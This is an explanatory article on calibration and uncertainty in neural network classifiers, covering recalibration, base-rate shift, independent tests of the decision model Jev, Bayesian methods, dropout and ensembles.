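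It also examined whether users should prefer a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. In one pair of ResNets, the first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the second had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The researchers simulated a system that abstains, for a fixed penalty, on the images where its confidence is lowest. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the system abstained on more than 70% of images, though the accuracy gap in this pair was about nine times the calibration gap. Other model families gave the same result.

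More recent networks can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet and found this problem in the newer ones. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The paper suggests that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine because it leads to caution, but it can also lead to needless treatment. If a network reports 88% for "no disease" when it should report 95%, the risk of disease appears to be 12% instead of 5%, which would put the patient above a treatment threshold of 10%.

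Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on four sets of medical images, ranging in size from about 800 images to more than 110,000. The convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. A good result on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that an architecture will be well calibrated in a hospital.

### When minimising the loss is enough

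*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a condition for calibration that does not require the network to find the true probability for every input. The results cover events with two outcomes and use the average loss over the whole population of cases, including those outside the training data.

A network is miscalibrated exactly when some fixed rule for correcting its outputs, such as replacing every 5% with 15%, would lower a strictly proper loss.

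Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also proves an approximate version. It allows only gentle rules, in which the size of the correction changes no faster than the probability itself. A gentle rule could not add ten percentage points to an output of 5% and nothing to an output of 6%. Write G for the largest reduction in average squared loss that any gentle rule can achieve. Write S for the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that uses smoothly varying weights instead of bins. Then

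S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

If no gentle rule can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if a network's smooth calibration error is small, no gentle rule can lower its loss by much. A similar result holds for the logarithmic loss when the corrections are applied to the logits.

Logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, can be miscalibrated even when it minimizes a proper loss. It fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases are negative, with measurements spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with measurements spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The curve with the lowest loss gives about 67% at a measurement of 0.5, where the true probability is 50%, and about 90% at 1.5,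 where it is 100%. A gentle rule for adjusting these outputs could improve them, but logistic regression can't represent the adjusted curve.

A deep network can use a few extra layers to represent a rule that gently adjusts its predictions. The researchers argue that a well-trained network should already have made any improvement this easy. They prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises the loss plus a penalty on complexity, provided that adding the rule increases complexity only a little. For ordinary training, it remains a conjecture.

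The theory is consistent with the 2017 results because those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Large language models often go through their training text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text. This may explain why they tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, although later stages of training can change that.

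In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell cars from trucks in small synthetic images. One Vision Transformer went through the same 10,000 images many times. Early in training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though its test error was above 20%. By the end it had fitted the training images, and its ECE on test images was close to its test error. Unlimited growth of the logits would lead to about the same result, because a network that gives 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE exactly equal to its error rate. When the researchers used new images for every pass, the ECE on test images stayed at about 0.05 or less.

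Carrell and colleagues found that networks were almost always calibrated on their training images. They also found, across several architectures, that the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between training and test images was never larger than the difference in error rate. Together, these findings imply that a network with similar error rates on training and test images will be well calibrated on the test images. Carrell and colleagues present both findings as regularities that can have exceptions.

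*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The network's ECE on the training images rose at first and fell only later in training. When the researchers used Muon, a recent method for adjusting the weights, ECE on the training images fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images. They link this overconfidence to the network's unusually large margins. Good calibration on training images is therefore not a reliable guide to calibration in use.

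This explanation fits less clearly with the finding that a 300-fold difference in pretraining data did not consistently affect calibration. Those models all finished training on the same ImageNet photographs, so the extra images may have done little to prevent overfitting in that final stage.

### Changes to training and their costs

Weight decay and additional data both limit overfitting. Other methods change what the network learns to output. Label smoothing, for example, sets the training target for the correct answer below the usual 100%. *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks* used it on a classifier with 52 answers, with a target of 85% for the correct answer and the other 15% split evenly among the rest. The loss is then lowest when the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others by about 5.7, so widening the gap further doesn't reduce the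 loss.

With label smoothing, a network no longer gets the best expected score by outputting true probabilities. Suppose a network that predicts whether patients have a disease is trained with targets of 85% for those who do and 15% for those who don't, instead of 100% and 0%. For a patient with a true risk of 5%, the output with the lowest expected loss is 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 15% = 18.5%. Even a patient with no risk would get 15%. A hospital that treats anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat everyone, unless someone corrected the outputs first. Weaker smoothing causes a smaller error of the same kind.

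Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the true label and γ is a setting, often 2. With γ = 2, the loss falls to a quarter of its usual value when p is 0.5 and to a hundredth when p is 0.9, so raising confidence that is already high reduces the loss much less than it would without the multiplier. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients* (2025) interprets the multiplier as an estimate of how difficult each example is.

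Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule either. When γ is 2 and the true risk is 5%, the output with the lowest expected loss is about 25%. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the two may not cancel exactly. Dual focal loss, a later version that also takes account of the second most probable answer, was meant to reduce the underconfidence.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% mole and 30% wart has targets of 70% and 30%, so the network learns to give intermediate probabilities to images that fall between its training examples. But the network trains on artificial images and can be underconfident on real ones. Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining methods like mixup with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, can make calibration worse.

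ConvNeXt's training used both label smoothing and mixup, which may be why it was underconfident, although Hekler and colleagues did not test the causes separately.

Newer proposals act more directly on the margins or the logits. Morosini and colleagues designed a loss that targets examples with small or negative margins, including images that the network would misclassify after a slight change. The loss improved calibration on test images without reducing accuracy, and it helped most with the Muon optimizer, but the experiments covered only small image tasks. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* trains a network to revise its probabilities over several steps. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, including early ones where the answer is still ambiguous and extreme logits are heavily penalised, the best logits are finite. The network learns more slowly than it would with standard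 training.

### Training on noise first

*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024), a study from KAIST, a South Korean university, looks for the cause of overconfidence before training begins. Cheon and Paik point out that the random weights a network normally starts with already make it favour some answers over others. With ten possible answers and no knowledge, its confidence in each should be 10%, but random weights produce unequal logits, which raise its confidence in the top answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026, according to KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), but the details here come from the preprint.

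The proposed remedy is a short phase of training on meaningless data. The researchers generated images of random noise and gave each a random label from the ten categories, with new images and labels at every step. Since the labels have nothing to do with the images, the network can't learn to predict them, and it minimizes its expected loss by giving every category a 10% probability. During this phase, the loss fell while accuracy stayed at chance. Confidence on real photographs, which the network had not yet trained on, also moved towards 10%.

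The researchers then trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 photographs in the usual way, varying the depth from two to six layers and the training set from 500 to 32,000 images. They compared these with the same networks trained without the noise phase. Noise training reduced the ECE at every combination of depth and training set size, and the effect was largest for deep networks with little data. In the main comparison, they trained ten six-layer networks of each kind on 4,000 images. Average confidence was clearly higher than average accuracy in the networks that skipped the noise phase (p < 0.001). The researchers could not detect a difference in the networks that had it (p = 0.43), though ten networks might be too few to reveal a small one. The noise phase also raised accuracy.

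Starting with noise also helped with unfamiliar images. After training on CIFAR-10, the networks received photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the dataset's ten categories. The networks that had started with noise were less confident about these photographs, so their confidence was a better way to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Cheon and Paik conclude that random initialisation is an underlying cause of miscalibration. Their experiments show that the starting point affects calibration after training, at least in small networks. But a random start doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem, because the networks that Carrell and colleagues trained on a constant supply of new images stayed well calibrated without any noise phase. Cheon and Paik's own networks, when trained without noise, were more overconfident if they had more layers or fewer images, as we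 would expect if overfitting were the cause. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks. They expect their method to work in large language models but have not tested it there.

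## Recalibration, and what happens when the data change

A hospital can recalibrate an overconfident network without retraining it, by fitting a small function that turns each output into a better probability. Fitting the function requires labelled cases that the network did not train on. Carrell and colleagues found that a network is nearly always calibrated on its own training cases, so a function fitted to those would correct little. The usual recalibration methods are Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

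### How the corrections work

John Platt devised Platt scaling in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine. It suits yes-or-no questions. Let s be the network's score for "disease", such as the difference between its two logits. The corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The procedure adjusts only a and b, to minimise the logarithmic loss on the labelled cases. The slope a makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and the intercept b moves them all up or down. As long as a is positive, patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. However, b can move patients across a treatment threshold. Platt also advised softening the labels, which stops a small set of them from producing extreme probabilities. With 20 ill and 80 healthy patients, the targets become 21/22 (95.5%) and 1/82 (1.2%) instead of 100% and 0%.

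Temperature scaling works with any number of answers and fits only one number, the temperature T, again by minimising the logarithmic loss. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same because if z₁ is larger than z₂, then z₁/T is larger than z₂/T for any positive T, the exponential keeps that order, and the softmax divides both by the same total. For the earlier network with 88% accuracy and a margin of 6 on every image, a temperature of 3 cuts the margin to 2 and the confidence from 99.8% to 88%, while the accuracy stays at 88%.

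With more than two answers, temperature scaling can still change which images have the lowest confidence. Suppose the top answer for one image has a single serious rival, with a margin of 2, and the top answer for a second image has 99 rivals, each with a margin of 7. Their confidences are 88% and 92%. At a temperature of 2 they become 73% and 25%, so a system that sends its least confident image to a doctor would send the second image instead of the first.

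Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. It reduced the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections often did worse. One multiplied the logits by a full matrix, which required fitting about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 images and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It sorts the labelled cases by score and finds the probabilities that minimize squared error while never falling as the score rises. Suppose five patients, ordered from lowest score to highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 means healthy and 1 means ill. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving risks of 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. A new patient with a high score would then get a 100% risk based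 on two people. The estimates become reliable with thousands of cases, but the software company LlamaIndex warns that the method tends to overfit small sets.

### When the base rate changes

All of these methods calibrate the network to the labeled cases. If the mix of cases later changes, the network can become miscalibrated even though it hasn't changed. Google PAIR demonstrates this with a rain classifier that loses its calibration when rain becomes less frequent.

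A simple example shows how to calculate the size of the error. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and its network estimates each patient's risk as either 40% or 6.7%. These estimates are calibrated at the hospital. A local clinic then adopts the network, but only 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease. At both sites, the network gives the 40% estimate to 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The results for 1,000 patients at each site are as follows.

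| Network's output | Hospital: patients | Hospital: ill | Clinic: patients | Clinic: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 160 (40%) | 310 | 16 (5.2%) |
| 6.7% | 600 | 40 (6.7%) | 690 | 4 (0.6%) |

The ECE is zero at the hospital and 0.15 at the clinic. The AUROC is 0.75 at both, so checking discrimination would not reveal the problem. With the earlier losses of 9 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless treatment, the threshold is 10%, and both sites treat the patients with the higher output. The loss per patient at the hospital is then 0.60, compared with 0.80 for treating everyone and 1.80 for treating no one. At the clinic it is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.18 the clinic would get by switching the network off and treating no one.

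The clinic can correct the probabilities if it knows its own base rate. Write π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one, and convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). Then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.08, which lowers the model's outputs from 40% to 5.2% and from 6.7% to 0.6%. Both are below the threshold, so the clinic treats no one. The correction is a Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −2.5. Temperature scaling can't reproduce it, because it applies the same temperature to every output, and the 40% output would need a temperature of 0.14 while the 6.7% output would need 0.51.

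The formula assumes that the network's outputs for ill patients have the same distribution at both sites, and that its outputs for healthy patients do too. If the clinic also has an older scanner, these distributions change, and knowing the base rate is no longer enough to recalibrate the outputs.

### Damaged and unfamiliar inputs

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues studied changes of this second kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty, and good calibration on clean photographs usually didn't mean good calibration on damaged ones. A temperature fitted on clean photographs worked well on clean and slightly damaged ones, but did much worse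 than ensembles on more severely damaged ones.

This happens because the temperature stays fixed while accuracy falls. Suppose blur reduces the accuracy of the network in the earlier example from 88% to 60%, and its margin from 6 to 4.5. With the temperature still at 3, the network's confidence is 82%. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of about 11, which nobody could work out from clean images.

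This result holds only in part for newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that calibration declined less under shift in recent architectures. In 2025 Hekler and colleagues found that the newer classifiers they tested, which were underconfident on ordinary test images, were better calibrated than older ones when the images changed. This may be because accuracy falls faster than confidence on difficult images, so a network that starts out underconfident can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. Recalibration on ordinary images removes that initial underconfidence, which would fit their other finding that recalibration became less reliable as the shift grew and sometimes made calibration worse.

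Overconfidence far from the training data has a mathematical cause. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at edges. If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, it eventually crosses the last edge, and from there every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the top logits change at exactly the same rate, the margin between the largest and the next grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that this happens in almost every direction.

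Suppose a network predicts disease from one blood measurement, was trained on values up to 10, and computes its margin for "disease" as half the measurement minus 3 whenever the measurement is above 8. At 10 the margin is 2 and the confidence is 88%. If a nurse leaves out the decimal point and enters 10.0 as 100, the margin is 47 and the confidence is 100% to eighteen decimal places. Dividing by a temperature of 3 reduces the margin to about 16, which still gives almost complete certainty. Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph cannot be infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem applies less directly to image classifiers than to networks that take unbounded numbers as input.

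### One fixed model for every customer

Since September 2026, several companies have sold networks that return probabilities for whatever classification task a customer describes. Each customer has different data, so whether one network can be calibrated for all of them now matters commercially. The first of these "decision models" was Jev, from a company called TypeSafe. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains that the user sends a text with one or more questions, and Jev returns numbers instead of writing an answer. The questions can be yes-or-no, choices from a list or ratings on a scale. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists rivals from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

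TypeSafe's founder claims in the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), that a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions gives all of Jev's answers "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". The post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes discrimination rather than calibration. The overconfident 90/70 model from the earlier table would also fit that description. *Jev CEO*, AI Engineer's profile of the founder, gives calibration in the usual sense as the company's goal.

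TypeSafe did not publish calibration figures with the launch. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that the launch post uses the predictions of the largest language models as its reference probabilities. Agreement with those predictions would show that Jev is calibrated only if those models are calibrated themselves.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that the claim cannot hold in general. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mixtures of email. Every account uses the same weights (PromptQL, *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*), so Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same email and question. That probability may match the frequency of spam at one company but not at the other, just as the hospital's network failed at the clinic.

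The argument is sound, but its title goes too far. A fixed model can be calibrated on many datasets, and one that was always certain and always right would be calibrated on all of them. Users could also put their base rate in the question, though Jev probably wouldn't use it well. Molas cites a user who asked about a fair coin and got a 92% chance of heads. In a similar test that Islam cites, Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die, chose the same face every time with an average probability of 83%, and was right on 19% of them. The questions are artificial, but the correct probability followed directly from the prompt.

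### What the independent tests found

The largest test supports the claim on average. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran version 1.13 on 37 public datasets. The ECE was 0.028 across 279,925 multiple-choice answers from 22 of them, but it ranged from 0.003 for identifying a text's language to 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short message. Three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers, and weighting all 22 datasets equally gives an average of 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, and the error was generally largest where accuracy was lowest. A customer with a difficult task therefore can't rely on the overall figure.

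Jev made a different error with rare events, which it overestimated. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions that a comment might express, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, though only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions.

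Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found the same tendency in police reports of Texas road crashes. They asked Jev whether each report mentioned factors such as a tired driver or a vehicle defect, and compared its probabilities with 2,416 human judgments. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, against a true rate of 2.7%. The ECE was 0.023, only slightly better than the 0.027 a model would have scored by answering 0% every time, so it doesn't show that Jev was better calibrated here than in the other tests. Part of the overestimate comes from rounding. On these yes-or-no questions, Jev's probabilities had two decimal places and never went below 1%, so it could not give a correct probability for something that appeared in only one report in 500, such as a mention of pregnancy.

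Jev did worse on judgments that people disagree about. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested it on 7,977 items from 18 tasks, including detecting hate speech and judging politeness. Jev's median ECE was 0.157. Of 19 language models that stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, 16 were worse calibrated than Jev, but the best had a median ECE of 0.066. On a task about empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, Jev's ECE was 0.538. When Jev was at least 90% confident on this task, it was right 38% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the same answer. No task had more than 500 items, which is too few to measure small calibration errors, but an error of 0.538 is far too large to be chance.

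Islam and Deußer and colleagues found nearly the same ECE when they tested Jev on customer messages to a bank, each belonging to one of 77 categories. Islam found an ECE of 0.086 on 1,232 messages, and Deußer and colleagues found 0.087 on 3,076 messages from the same dataset. In Islam's test, answers given with 100% confidence were right 97.5% of the time, but answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

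These figures all apply to version 1.13. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested the newer 1.14 on tasks that include images and reported an average ECE of 0.045. Those tasks differ too much from the earlier ones to show whether calibration improved. Customers who have corrected one version's probabilities need to check the correction again on the next version, because it was fitted to the old outputs.

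Jev's calibration may not come from its special training method. Deußer and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model with downloadable weights, and read its probabilities directly from the logits. Averaged over 33 datasets, its ECE was 0.075, against 0.074 for Jev. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) took a similar approach with another open model, Gemma 4 31B, and corrected its overconfidence by temperature scaling. On their 2,352 questions, Gemma scored 79.6 on a scale that combines accuracy and calibration, and Jev scored 80.1. With further training, Gemma reached 89.0.

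Geuter and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each of the three kinds of question, using types of task that were not in the training data. They never let it fall below 1, so the correction can lower confidence but not raise it. Their software then moves any yes-or-no probability between 20% and 80% to 19.9% or 80.1%, whichever is nearer. They do not explain why, though the public leaderboard for these models treats a middle range of probabilities as abstention. The change can reverse a decision. The man in the earlier example, who wanted a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more, would decline one at a risk of 25% because the software would report it as 19.9%.

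### What a small labelled set can repair

Molas advises customers to fit Platt scaling on a few hundred of their own labelled examples, and judging by the tests, this often works. Rafe and Das fitted it on half of their crash reports and tested it on the other half. The ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.007, and isotonic regression did equally well. The human labelling took about 3.4 hours per person.

A single temperature needs even fewer labels. In Islam's test, fitting one on 50 messages reduced the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 messages reduced it only to 0.058. More labels hardly helped because a single temperature cannot correct confidence that is about right at the top of the scale and far too high in the middle. Some of the remaining ECE may also be due to its upward bias when computed on about a thousand cases.

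Customers see only Jev's probabilities, but they can apply a temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. This is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. At a temperature of 2, for example, 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. But a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Jev gave the correct category a probability of zero in 6.2% of Islam's messages, and no temperature could have raised it.

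Customers who need only a decision at one fixed cut-off can use the labels to choose it and leave the probabilities uncorrected. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples to choose cut-offs for finding unfair clauses in terms-of-service agreements. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses caught, rose from 0.50 to 0.75.

Labels help much less when the model cannot tell the cases apart. On a set of German contract clauses, some of them void under German law, Deußer and colleagues found no better cut-off than the default of 50%, so the F1 score stayed at 0.20. On the empathy task, a correction could lower Jev's confidence to about 38%, which would be calibrated but would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

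Rare events need more labels than these totals suggest, because the set must contain enough positive cases. Rafe and Das fitted a separate correction only where they had at least 20 positive examples, which ruled out 5 of their 16 questions. The correction improved 10 of the other 11. For questions with only five positive examples, choosing a new cut-off appeared to bring large gains, but the best cut-off varied so much between samples that they treated the gains as noise. At the clinic in the earlier example, where 2% of patients are ill, 300 labelled patients would include about six with the disease, and finding 20 would take about 1,000.

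## Data uncertainty, model uncertainty and the methods that estimate them

Recalibration can correct a probability without showing where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a network estimates that a patient has a 50% chance of disease. Half of patients with such scans may be ill, with nothing in the scan to distinguish them from the rest. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Alternatively, the network may have trained on too few scans of this type to learn how often these patients are ill. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

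*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the usual definition that more data or knowledge can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. In one of its examples, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can have a best estimate of 20% but be very unsure of it because she has little data.

If the hospital must act at once, the source of the uncertainty may not matter, because the expected utility of each action depends only on the probability. The source matters when the hospital can do something else first. Labelling more scans of an unfamiliar type reduces model uncertainty, so a developer who can label only 1,000 scans should choose those with high model uncertainty. A specialist who has seen many similar scans can also help by reviewing the same scan. Neither step helps when half of the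 patients with identical scans are ill, but a blood test might, because it adds information that the scan lacks. As *JUCAL* points out, measuring additional features can reduce data uncertainty, so it is "irreducible" only if the inputs stay the same.

### Splitting the uncertainty with entropy

Entropy measures how undecided a probability leaves the answer. For a yes-or-no question it is, in bits,

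H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at 50%, about 0.08 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes several models that all fit the training data. Write p₁ to p_M for their probabilities and p̄ for the average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, which is the average of the models' entropies, represents data uncertainty because it is the uncertainty we would expect to have left if we knew which model was right. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It represents model uncertainty and equals the number of bits we would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model was right. It is zero when all the models agree and positive otherwise.

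| Probabilities from two models | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Data uncertainty (bits) | Model uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A system that reported only the average would treat these three patients alike. Finding out which model is right would almost settle the diagnosis when one gives 99% and the other 1%, but it would not help when both give 50%.

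Yarin Gal popularised this interpretation of the formula in 2016, and it is still the most widely used. It does not specify how to obtain the several models, and the main methods differ mostly in how they do this.

### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps every setting and gives each one a probability. It starts from a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over the weights w chosen before seeing any data, usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

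p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Settings that make the training labels more probable gain weight. To predict the answer y for a new input x, the network averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Suppose only two settings, A and B, were possible, with equal prior probabilities. If the training labels are three times as probable under A as under B, the posterior is 75% for A and 25% for B. For a new patient, the predicted risk of disease is 5% under A and 45% under B. The Bayesian prediction is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 45% = 15%. Ordinary training would keep only A, so its prediction would be 5%. With the earlier treatment threshold of 10%, the patient would be treated based on the Bayesian prediction but not based on the ordinary one. The total uncertainty is 0.61 bits, of which 0.15 bits are model uncertainty.

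A real network has millions of weights or more, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. This roughly doubles the number of values to store. The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and fits a bell-shaped distribution around its final weights, making it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. Both methods usually cover only the region around one solution, although very different weights may fit the data equally well.

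Sampling methods can in principle do better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior, and records that position at intervals. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested methods that need less computation than HMC by comparing their predictions with HMC's. They ran HMC on 512 of Google's specialised chips to sample the weights of a 20-layer ResNet that sorts the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Drawing 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

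| Method | Accuracy | Same top answer as HMC | Average difference from HMC's probabilities | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Best approximate sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

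The difference in the fourth column is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two methods' probabilities for the ten categories, averaged over the test images. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others, so it shows about the best agreement we can expect.

An ensemble of separately trained networks came closer to the posterior than variational inference did, although variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior and many researchers had regarded ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. The approximate sampler, which uses small batches of data to save computation, came closest. Better approximations also tended to be more accurate on clean photographs, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives a nearly exact posterior, did worst on damaged ones, so a hospital with an ageing scanner would have done better with the ensemble than with HMC.

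No test can prove that HMC has found the whole posterior, though Izmailov and colleagues saw no sign in the predictions that it had missed anything important. Their main results also come from small networks trained without the altered copies of images that developers normally add to the training data.

The prior is also often criticized. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis on making Bayesian methods practical, concedes that nobody can interpret the effect of an individual weight, so nobody can design an informative prior for it. This may matter less than it seems, since Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of priors gave similar results, all better than ordinary training, and that architecture mattered much more.

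### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which makes the network rely less on any single unit. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Their procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the results as predictions from different models. The average of these results is the prediction, and the entropy formula splits the uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

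The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but 20 runs take 20 times as much computation as one. Ian Osband raised a more basic objection in 2016, that the spread of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the logit for disease. With a dropout rate of 50%, the usual implementation doubles the unit's contribution when it is present, so it adds either 0 or 4. If data from a hundred times as many patients confirm that 2 is the right value, a posterior would narrow, but the unit would still add either 0 or 4, because the developer set the dropout rate and the data did not change it.

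A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler. The developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights, usually with the data in a different order, and averages their probabilities. Storage, training time and prediction time all rise with the number of members, and *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) lists all three as reasons why ensembles scale poorly. For language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that an ensemble of three needs about three times the peak memory of a single model and calls this prohibitive above 30 billion weights.

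Ensembles have usually justified their extra computation when researchers compared them with methods that need less. In Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 tests on damaged photographs, ensembles did better overall than dropout and variational inference, and about five members gave most of the benefit. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, the 32-billion-weight language model Qwen2.5-32B, and repeated each method three times. Deep ensembles were often the best on all three measures. However, ordinary fine-tuning calibrated this model much better than it had smaller ones, so an ensemble had less to improve.

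A developer with enough memory for an ensemble of three copies of a model could instead use one model three times the size. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared these options in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, holding the total number of weights and the amount of data fixed. They found that ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model as the total number of weights grows.

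Their explanation starts from a limitation of every ensemble. The average loss of the members, above the minimum that any model could reach, has two parts:

average excess loss = disagreement + excess loss of the ensemble

Disagreement here is the amount by which combining the members lowers the loss. It does not measure the error that remains in the combined prediction. If every member predicts a 5% risk for a group of patients of whom 15% are ill, the members agree and the mutual information is zero, although all of them are wrong. Networks that all predict the base rate for every patient also agree, and a calibration check would not reveal that they fail to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

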